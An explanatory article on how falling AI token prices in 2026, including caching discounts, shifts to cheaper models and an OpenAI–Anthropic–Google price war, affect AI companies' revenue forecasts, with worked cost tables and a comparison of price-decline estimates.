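# Falling AI token prices and their effect on AI companies' revenue forecasts and valuations

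## How do AI companies earn money from tokens?

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, develop large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and do office work. They charge for much of this work by the amount of text their models process, measured in tokens, which are small pieces of words. Token prices have fallen steeply for years, and fastest in 2026, but sales have still grown quickly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September 2026 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation depends on a forecast of far larger sales, and any sales forecast assumes a price. If prices fall faster than usage grows, the forecast is too high.

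### Tokens and inference

A token is often a short word, and sometimes part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so a request of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. In *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, told Lauricella that one word cost about 0.0033 cents with Claude Opus 5, which was then priced at $25 per million output tokens.

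Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chips can process a request's tokens in parallel because the whole text is available from the start. But each output token depends on the ones before it, so it needs its own pass through the model. This is the main reason output costs more than input. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists prices for models that the two companies released in September 2026, and every one cost five times as much per output token as per input token. Many models also write long reasoning before they answer, and companies charge for that reasoning as output.

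Cached input is text at the start of a request that the AI company has already processed in an earlier one. Agents, the heaviest users of tokens, are models running in a loop: the model opens a file, edits it, runs a test, reads the result and picks the next step. A model retains nothing between requests, so the software around it resends the whole history at every step. The AI company stores the intermediate results of its computation and loads them when the next request begins with the same text. Loading costs much less than recomputing, and companies pass on part of the saving as a discount.

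The re-reading adds up quickly. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history, for 200,000 tokens of new text. Step 2 re-reads 5,000 old tokens, step 3 re-reads 10,000, and so on up to 195,000 at step 40, for a total of 3.9 million. About 95% of the input is therefore text the model has already processed. Woolf's figures for real coding agents are similar, with the provider finding the earlier text in its cache around 90–100% of the time.

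Storing the text also costs money. Willison quotes OpenAI's announcement that writing text into the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input rate for GPT-5.6 and later models, while reading it back was discounted by 90% at the time.

### Metered access, subscriptions and cloud marketplaces

Developers and businesses that build their own software on a model mostly pay by the meter. Their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls another, and the AI company counts the tokens. OpenAI gives customers the formula:

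token charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached-input rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

Rates are per million tokens, and "input" here means uncached input tokens. Metered customers can usually stop whenever they like. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. This information came from the S-1, the prospectus that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend by offering discounted token rates.

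Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for an allowance of usage. ChatGPT's more expensive plans, for example, include the strongest version of GPT-6, but Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company, notes that messages are capped weekly or monthly. Subscribers aren't billed per token, so their effective price per token depends on how much they use. On a hypothetical $20 plan, someone who uses 10 million tokens in a month pays $2 per million, and someone who uses 100 million pays 20 cents per million. Subscription fees are therefore much less sensitive to token prices than metered sales are. When OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20% in August 2026, it left the fees for its Plus, Pro and Business plans unchanged, Outlook Business reported. The allowance can change, however, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it has altered usage limits before and may do so again.

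AI companies also sell their models through cloud marketplaces, mostly for metered use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power to businesses, resell models such as Claude and GPT, so customers can buy them on their existing cloud bills. Prices there tend to follow the AI company's own. Amazon passed on OpenAI's August price cut the day OpenAI announced it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, lists identical prices for that newer model at OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, with 10% more for customers who want their requests handled in a particular region.

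Sales through cloud partners complicate revenue comparisons between AI companies. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and books the partner's share as a sales cost. On sales through Microsoft, OpenAI counts only its own cut, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Accounting rules permit both methods, so the same sale can add five times as much to Anthropic's reported revenue as to OpenAI's.

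### Which companies depend most on the meter

Of the two large companies, Anthropic depends far more on metered sales. In the first half of 2026, it earned $13.06 billion (80%) from usage and $3.22 billion (20%) from subscriptions, according to the notes to its accounts, cited by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. In 2025 the split was 83% to 17%. Subscriptions include company plans, so individual subscribers account for less than a fifth of revenue, possibly much less. Sales through the three big cloud providers made up about 48% of total revenue, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic also has no advertising business, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

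Spending varies widely across Anthropic's products, which include a platform for developers, a coding agent called Claude Code and an agent for office work called Claude Cowork. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person on Anthropic's enterprise plan who does not use Claude Code. The top 5% of those who do use it spend about 20 times as much, according to 极客公园. So much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers whose requests are long and repetitive, and the cached-input rate matters a lot to them.

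OpenAI's revenue comes from a broader mix of sources. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2026 that business customers and consumers each bring in about half of revenue. Consumer revenue comes from subscriptions and, since early 2026, advertising, which by the end of August was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI has not said how much of the business half comes from the API, but that half also includes company subscriptions, so metered sales are probably less than half of total revenue. Google also sells its Gemini models by the token, but it earns most of its money from advertising, so a fall in token prices threatens a much smaller part of its business.

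### List price and effective price

The list price is the price per million tokens that a company publishes for a model. The effective price is the average price customers pay per million tokens after discounts, caching and the choice of cheaper models. The gap between the two can be very large.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives three main rates for GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model released at the end of September 2026: $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million cached input tokens. At these rates, a coding agent's request with 100,000 input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens would cost about 3 cents.

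| Kind of token | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5,000 | $2.00 | $0.0100 |
| Cached input | 95,000 | $0.10 | $0.0095 |
| Output | 1,000 | $10.00 | $0.0100 |
| Total | 101,000 | | $0.0295 |

The request costs about 3 cents for 101,000 tokens, an effective price of roughly $0.29 per million. That is about a seventh of the list price for input and a thirty-fourth of the list price for output. The bill should be slightly higher if the 5,000 new tokens are cached, since the agent will reuse them in its next step. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes, instead of the normal $2, which brings the total to $0.032.

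Cached tokens make up 94% of the tokens in this request but only about a third of its cost. Woolf writes that cache reads make up 96–99% of "total token expenditure" when agents write code. That is believable as a share of tokens, but it looks much too high as a share of money, at least for a request like this one. Anyone who reads it as a share of money will overestimate how much a cut in the cached rate saves.

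Small changes to the same request move the effective price a long way:

| The same request | Charge | Effective price per million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, nothing cached | $0.2100 | $2.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% cached | $0.0295 | $0.29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% cached, fast mode | $0.0590 | $0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 95% cached | $0.1950 | $1.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 95% cached | $0.0020 | $0.02 |

Astra was OpenAI's strongest model when the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, and Luna is a small, cheap model. Fast mode doubles every rate in exchange for quicker answers. OpenAI charges half the standard rates for batch jobs, which suit customers who can wait. Agents usually can't, because they need each answer before they can take the next step. OpenAI also adds 10% for regional processing and charges separately for tools such as web search.

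The effective price of tokens depends on which models customers use, so list prices alone are not enough to estimate revenue. A customer who moves this workload from Astra to Sol cuts its effective price by 85%, although OpenAI has not changed any list prices. OpenAI encouraged this switch by advertising "near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price" in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Conversely, if customers adopt a new, more expensive model, the effective price can rise while the list prices of existing models stay the same or fall.

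What matters for income is the effective price, because of a simple identity:

revenue = effective price × tokens sold

Token revenue equals the effective price times the number of tokens sold, because the effective price is defined as token revenue divided by tokens sold. This excludes advertising revenue and the tokens that companies give to free users. Subscriptions are included, but when a subscriber uses more tokens, the company collects the same fee, so the effective price falls and revenue stays the same. With metered sales, each extra token adds revenue, and a lower price reduces the revenue from every token the company would have sold anyway.

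One example is Vercel, a software company whose gateway passes developers' requests to many different models. Rolfes cites its figures for July 2026, when the average price per token fell 13.6%, the number of tokens rose 59%, and spending rose 37% (0.864 × 1.59 ≈ 1.37). The extra tokens more than made up for the lower price that month. The price kept falling, though, and Woolf puts Vercel's average in October at 43.3% of its April level.

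## How fast are token prices falling?

Estimates of how fast token prices are falling range from about 18% to 99.9% (900-fold) a year, and most of the gap comes from measuring different prices. Some researchers fix a level of quality and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Others track the list prices of cheap, mid-priced and top models separately. A few companies calculate the effective price by dividing what customers spent by the number of tokens they bought.

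### Constant-quality price

The constant-quality price is the lowest price at which a customer can buy a fixed level of performance on a benchmark, a standard test for models. To measure it, researchers pick a score and track over time the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

The best-known early estimate, from Appenzeller's *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is that prices fall tenfold every year. Appenzeller tracked the price of reaching two scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge: 42, which GPT-3 reached, and 83, roughly the level of GPT-4. When GPT-3 opened to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a 1,000-fold fall. The price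 of scoring 83 fell about 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out, or roughly twelvefold a year. Appenzeller warned that developers can train on a test's questions, so a tiny model that matches GPT-3's score may still be less useful than GPT-3 was.

Epoch AI, a research institute, repeated the analysis in 2025 with six benchmarks and many more thresholds. Each time a model beat every earlier model on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch kept only the models that met it at a lower price than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices to estimate the yearly rate of decline. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $6 in February 2024, 50 cents a month later and 12 cents that December. The fitted line gives a 40-fold decline per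 year.

Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, token prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Two rows from Epoch AI's data, one at each end of the range, show why it is so wide.

| Performance to match | First price | Last price | Time between | Total fall | Fitted yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) on a coding test | $3.25 | $0.12 | 18 months | 27-fold | about 9-fold |
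| GPT-4o (May 2024) on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | 62-fold | about 900-fold |

Both rows end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, at the same price. The total falls differ by a little over a factor of two, but the second took only seven months. Its 62-fold fall becomes 900-fold when extrapolated to a year, though no price actually fell that much in a year. That trend also rests on four prices, the minimum that Epoch AI accepted, and the whole dataset has only 36. The median rate rose to 200-fold a year when the researchers excluded data from before January 2024, and they were unsure whether the fastest declines would last.

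Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at much lower numbers: a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. This team at MIT priced the whole test instead of the token. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark, including its written reasoning, by token prices from between April 2024 and October 2025. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × score + c × date

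The term c is the yearly change in cost with the score held fixed. The equation stretches the score scale near the top, where points are hardest to gain, so moving from 90% to 95% counts as much as moving from 50% to about 68%. The team fitted the equation only to models on the price frontier, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. With all models included, the decline was nearly half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the team had only 21 prices, and the margin of error includes zero decline.

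The rate of decline also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of matching the top band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of matching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A likely reason is that a newly reached score is expensive while only one or two companies sell it and gets cheaper once rivals catch up, whereas prices for older levels have little room left to fall. By October 2024, matching GPT-3's score on MMLU cost 7 cents per million tokens.

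The team gave three reasons for finding slower declines than Epoch AI did. They had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, their data missed the first years of the market, and they counted the extra tokens that newer models use. Those extra tokens matter a lot for reasoning models. If an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, and a newer one costs $2 and uses 20,000, the price per token has fallen 80%, but the price of the answer has doubled from 2 cents to 4. Epoch AI left reasoning models out for this reason. It did check that the cost of running its benchmarks had fallen about as fast as the price per token, but the check didn't cover reasoning models, where the two are most likely to differ.

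The measured rate of decline also depends on how input and output prices are weighted. Appenzeller took a plain average of the two, which puts GPT-4 at launch at $45 per million tokens. Epoch AI counted three input tokens for every output token, which gives $37.50. The weighting matters because input and output prices can fall at different rates, and in an earlier analysis Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found input prices falling almost twice as fast. For a coding agent that sends 100,000 input tokens to get 1,000 back, the average price per token therefore falls faster than either blend shows.

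Of these estimates, a 5- to 10-fold fall per year is probably the best guide to how quickly the cost of a fixed quality of work is dropping, because it includes reasoning models and uses the most data. But its data end in October 2025, before the price war of 2026.

More importantly for revenue, the MIT paper also found that while the cost of a given score fell steeply, the cost of running the tests on each new generation of models did not. That cost stayed about flat on SWE-bench Verified and rose on GPQA Diamond, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. Customers who always bought the best model therefore saved little or nothing.

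### List prices by tier

The same thing shows up in list prices when cheap and expensive models are kept apart. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to early 2026, sorted them into three tiers by price and market position, and fitted an exponential decline to each:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt), with a half-life of ln 2 / λ

Here P(t) is the input price after t years, and the half-life is the time the price takes to halve.

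| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Fall per year | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 0.19 |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 0.31 |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 0.03 |

Even economy-tier prices fall by only 47% a year, which is less than twofold, while the constant-quality price falls 5- to 10-fold. This is partly because the models in each tier keep improving. An economy model from 2026 does far more than one from 2023, and a buyer who only wanted 2023 quality could pay much less.

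The last column shows how much of the variation in prices the fitted curve accounts for. For flagships it is only 3%, so the half-life of 3.59 years is a poor description of their prices, and Du concludes that they don't decline steadily. They move in waves. A company launches a stronger model at a high price, rivals match it, and then another, still stronger model launches at a high price. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its reasoning model o1 in late 2024, the same as for GPT-3 at its launch.

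Du attributes much of this to a premium for reasoning. In the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per input token as other models. The quarterly ratios were 83, 19, 0.5 and 23. The ratio fell to 0.5 in the quarter when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for o1. Du takes this as evidence that the premium came from market power and that reasoning is not inherently that expensive to run. The first claim seems right for o1, but R1 was a different model from a different company, so its price can't establish what o1 cost to serve.

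Defining the tiers by dollar cut-offs is a weakness. A top model whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship tier, and this alone would make flagship prices look sticky. Du also applies the cut-offs inconsistently, using GPT-4, at $30, both as an example of a flagship and as the starting point of the middle tier's decline. With only 62 prices over six years, a few such choices could change the half-lives quite a bit, so the ranking of the tiers is more believable than the exact half-lives.

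Until recently, list prices fell mostly because new models replaced old ones. Lisk (2026) examined weekly data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and found that the list prices of individual models barely moved between August 2025 and February 2026. In the summer of 2026, companies also started cutting prices on models already on sale, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. But Google scheduled a price increase for two of its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens on 1 December 2026, according to the price list that Willison reproduced.

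### Effective price

Neither kind of study shows what customers pay on average. Measuring that requires data on actual purchases, and the result depends on how the data are collected and combined.

Suppose customers buy 90 million tokens from a model that charges 50 cents per million and 10 million tokens from one that charges $5 per million. They spend $45 on the first and $50 on the second. If every token counts equally, the average price is $95 divided by 100 million tokens, or $0.95 per million. If every dollar counts equally, the expensive model's price gets more than half the weight, and the average is $2.87 per million. Only the first average, multiplied by the number of tokens, equals the $95 that the sellers received.

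The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) is an index of the second kind. It weights list prices on OpenRouter by spending, with no discount for caching, and stood at $5.11 per million tokens on 22 October 2026, up 8.9% in a week. The same page puts daily spending at list prices at $32 million for 28.1 trillion tokens, or $1.14 per million when every token counts equally. OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. The 380 trillion tokens that one group of economists analysed from it were about 2% of monthly global AI usage, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026). Because OpenRouter is a service for comparing models, its users are more likely than most to switch to cheap ones.

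The most widely quoted index is the LLM Token Expenditure Index from Silicon Data, a market-data company. It gives a daily average price across more than 400 models from many providers. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes the average as weighted by expenditure, while Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, describes it as weighted by volume. The index's level fits volume weighting better, since weighting by expenditure tends to produce figures several times higher.

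According to Phillips, the index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 and fell below $1 in October, a drop of 54% in about five months. Measuring from the peak makes the decline look somewhat larger than it does over the index's full history. In August, at $1.62, the index was still above its level at launch the previous December, according to Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*. The average price therefore rose in the first half of the period since launch, while customers moved to more expensive models, and fell in the second.

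Ramp, which handles corporate spending for American businesses, has a narrower index that tracks what its customers pay per token to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American sellers, after caching and discounts. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* explains that the token data come from a tool for tracking AI bills, whose users lean slightly more towards technology companies than Ramp's wider customer base. The index leaves out open-weight models from other companies, so its fall reflects lower payments per token to OpenAI and Anthropic rather than a switch to those models.

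Ramp's published figures are inconsistent from one date to the next. In September 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gave an effective price of $0.68 per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. In October, Phillips reported a 48% fall from a peak of $1.22 in late February, which implies a price of about $0.63. The peak's date and height both changed, most likely because Ramp revised its figures as late transactions entered its data. According to the September letter, such additions had raised Ramp's July estimate of monthly AI spending per employee at the heaviest-spending firms from about $7,400 to $8,000. Measured from the old peak of $1.15, the October price would be down 45%, so about three of the seven extra percentage points come from the higher peak and the rest from a lower price.

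The average also hides a large difference between the two sellers. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI's effective price on Ramp was 48 cents in early September and Anthropic's was 90 cents. The combined price was 68 cents, so OpenAI must have supplied a little over half of the tokens but received only about 37% of the money. If customers move work from Anthropic to OpenAI, the index falls even though neither company has changed its prices. New flagship models raise the index temporarily. Each company's average jumped when it launched an expensive model, Fable 5 at Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI, and then fell again.

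### How caching lowers the average

The market-research company YipitData points out that a rising share of cached input lowers the effective price even if list prices stay the same. Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, told Phillips that longer agent sessions are one cause of the price decline, because so much of what an agent reads is cached.

We can calculate the size of this effect from the two GPT-6.1 Sol requests in the previous section, which cost $2.08 per million tokens with nothing cached and $0.29 with 95% of the input cached. Suppose customers buy a billion tokens of each kind in one month, and the next month buy the same amount of uncached work and three times as much cached work.

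| | Uncached tokens | Cached-agent tokens | Revenue | Effective price per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | $2,370 | $1.19 |
| Month 2 | 1 billion | 3 billion | $2,950 | $0.74 |

The effective price falls 38% even though nobody cut a price or moved to a cheaper model, and the seller's revenue rises 24%. An index would record a steep price decline for the month, just as it would if OpenAI had cut its rates sharply.

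Caching may also explain why GPT-4o cost more than Claude Opus 4.6 in Ramp's April 2026 data. Ramp's customers paid an average of $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and $1.00 for Opus, which was much newer and stronger. Programmers use Opus for long agent sessions full of cached text, while older software probably sends GPT-4o short, separate requests with little text to reuse.

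None of the indexes separates the effects of caching, price cuts and moves to cheaper models, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the 2026 decline cost the AI companies money. Caching can't explain the whole decline. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes it to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. The share of tokens on Ramp going to the most advanced models fell from 53% at its August peak to 45% in early September.

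### The latest readings

The available gauges agree fairly well on 2026. Token prices roughly halved between spring and October, and the decline then sped up.

| Gauge | What it covers | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index | over 400 models, many providers | late May to October | −54% |
| Ramp index | American businesses buying from OpenAI and Anthropic | late February to October | −48% |
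| Vercel's gateway | developers using many models | April to October | −57% |
| Ramp, one-month change | as above | month to 11 November | −21% |

The last row comes from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. A 21% fall from October's level would put Ramp's price near 50 cents. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives a steeper drop of 39% in the volume-weighted average price between October and November. The article doesn't give the source of its data, but it highlights growth in cheap models from the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek, which Ramp's index excludes. That could account for much of the difference.

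The decline from spring to October 2026 was steep but not out of line with earlier years. Ramp had earlier reported a 75% fall in the year to March 2025, from $10 to $2.50 per million tokens. If the two series are comparable, the price then fell another 54% by the peak of March 2026, using the $1.15 figure. November's 21% drop was faster, and if repeated every month it would cut the price by 94% in a year. But one month is weak evidence for a yearly rate, just as seven months was weak evidence for the 900-fold figure, and a popular new flagship model could reverse some of the drop.

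### Which price matters for revenue

An AI company's revenue depends on its own effective price, not its list price. Customers have kept AI companies' income up mainly by spending much of their savings on better models, which the constant-quality price leaves out. In the year to March 2026, Ramp's customers paid about 54% less per token, while the MIT estimates imply that the cost of a fixed quality of work was falling by 80–90% a year.

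The gap between those two rates depends on customers continuing to move to better models. If they decide their current models are good enough, the effective price will start to follow the constant-quality price down, and forecasts based on the slower decline will be too high. The drop in the frontier share on Ramp between August and September was a small move in that direction.

A revenue forecaster needs both the price per token and the number of tokens, for the same customers over the same period. In the caching example, the effective price fell 38% in a month when revenue grew. Combining a market-wide index like Silicon Data's with one company's token count would give the wrong revenue figure, especially for Anthropic, whose customers on Ramp were paying nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI's.

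## Why are token prices falling?

Token prices are falling because AI companies spend less to serve each token, because they compete with one another and with open-weight models, and because customers are moving work to cheaper models. All three lower the average price customers pay per token, but they affect an AI company's revenue and profit differently.

| What changes | Price | Cost of serving | Left over |
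|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Serving cost halves, price stays | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Serving cost halves, company passes on the saving | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| A rival forces the price down by half, cost stays | $0.50 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| The customer moves to a model with half the price and half the cost | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.30 |

Lower serving costs on their own raise a company's profit. They lower token prices only if the company passes on the savings, which companies mostly do to win or keep customers or to sell many more tokens.

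### Serving a token costs less

Most of the cost of inference is chips and the electricity to run them, so a company saves money whenever it gets more tokens out of the same chip. Newer chips provide more computing power and faster memory per dollar. The other savings come from software and the models.

Batching means processing many customers' requests together. To write one token, a chip has to load the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced, from memory. One load can serve a single request or fifty, so the cost per request drops as the batch grows. Each customer waits longer in a larger batch, which limits how large batches can get.

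Lower-precision arithmetic stores each parameter with fewer digits. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on about a quarter as many chips, and loading its parameters moves a quarter as much data. The rounding can make the model slightly worse, which limits how far companies reduce precision.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, adds new material only at the end of the history and always lists its tools in the same order so that it can reuse as much cached text as possible (OpenAI, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, 2026). A change near the beginning would force the model to reprocess everything after it.

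According to the same post, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite its kernels, the programs that run the model's mathematics on the chips, and this and related work cut the cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI also made token generation more than 15% more efficient by improving its speculative decoding. In this technique, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass, so every correct guess saves a pass. If both gains apply to the whole cost, a token becomes about 30% cheaper to serve (0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). OpenAI also reports a large but unquantified saving from spreading requests more evenly across its chips.

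The biggest savings probably come from smaller models that match older, larger ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, performed as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, did a task about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Luna's successor, released three months after GPT-5.6 Sol, matched that much larger model on OpenAI's test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). OpenAI chose the tests and set the prices, so these figures mix real savings with price cuts and probably favor its models.

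In March 2026 Gartner (2026), a market-research firm, predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost AI companies over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, a fall of about 37% a year. The MIT team measured a much faster fall, of 80–90% a year, in the price of a fixed quality of work. Gartner's forecast is for a model of fixed size, so it leaves out the gains from smaller models catching up with larger ones. Thinner profit margins may also explain part of the gap.

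Gartner also expected AI companies to keep some of the savings. It argued that simple tokens would become nearly free while the computing for advanced reasoning stayed scarce, and that agents would need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, so customers' total bills would rise. So far, the prediction that companies would keep some of the savings looks doubtful for cheap models. Luna's input price, counting the move to its GPT-6 version, fell 90% between June and September 2026, as much as Gartner expected costs to fall in five years. Costs almost certainly didn't fall that far in three months, so either Luna's launch price included a large margin, or OpenAI later accepted a much smaller one, or both.

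### The 2026 price war

Anthropic made the last big price cut before 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* reported that the model cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, down from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1. Anthropic still charged $5 and $25 for Opus 5 in July 2026. By then, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30 and Luna at $1 and $6.

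On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Price cuts often come months after a launch, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that these came after three weeks. OpenAI credited its efficiency work, but that work covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Sol, whose price didn't change. Competition explains the uneven cuts better than lower costs do, because Luna faced the cheapest rivals. OpenAI's announcement included a chart of quality against cost per task, which Woolf reproduces. At its old price, Luna would have compared poorly on that chart with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

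Google cut prices around the same time. It launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, a mid-range model, at $1.50 per million input tokens on 21 July and halved the price to $0.75 within weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. On 13 August it released Gemini 3.7 Flash, also at $0.75, an introductory price that lasts until the end of the year.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at $2 for input and $10 for output, and planned to raise the prices to $3 and $15 on 1 September. On 10 August it cancelled the increase and made the lower prices permanent, according to a note added to its *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Forecasts of Sonnet revenue based on the higher prices therefore had to be cut by a third, unless higher volume made up the difference.

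OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for three months from 21 August. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a new version of its top model. It kept Fable 5's input and output prices but cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same list prices as Fable, $10 for input and $50 for output, but with cached input at $1.

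The busiest day was 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 and, about an hour later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Willison. OpenAI told Franzen that its new prices were permanent (*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). A week later it replaced GPT-6 Sol, which Woolf considered a dud, with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the price of cached input. In late October it added GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5, half the price of Sol (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens*, 2026).

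The companies cut input, output and cached rates by different amounts, so how much each cut lowers a customer's bill depends on the task. The table shows the cost of one coding-agent step with 5,000 new input tokens, 95,000 cached tokens and 1,000 output tokens, excluding cache-write fees.

| Date (2026) | Change | Cost before | Cost after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna cut | 2.05¢ | 0.41¢ | 80% |
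| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol cut | 10.25¢ | 7.80¢ | 24% |
| 1 September | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 19.50¢ | 12.38¢ | 37% |
| 22 September | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 9.75¢ | 5.90¢ | 39% |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 7.80¢ | 3.90¢ | 50% |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | 0.41¢ | 0.20¢ | 52% |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.90¢ | 2.95¢ | 24% |
| 27 October | GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra | 4.10¢ | 1.48¢ | 64% |

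On OpenAI's Sol line, the price of the step fell 71% in about three months, from 10.25 cents to 2.95 cents. Woolf estimated the saving on Fable 5.1 at 70–75%, about twice the figure in the table, by treating cached input as nearly the whole bill.

Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, attributes this to a 20% price cut and fewer tokens per task. But the price of cached input fell 60%, as the Opus row shows, so for a heavily cached request the lower prices alone produce nearly the whole 40% saving. If Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens, these customers save more, and the lower prices and lower volume both reduce Anthropic's sales.

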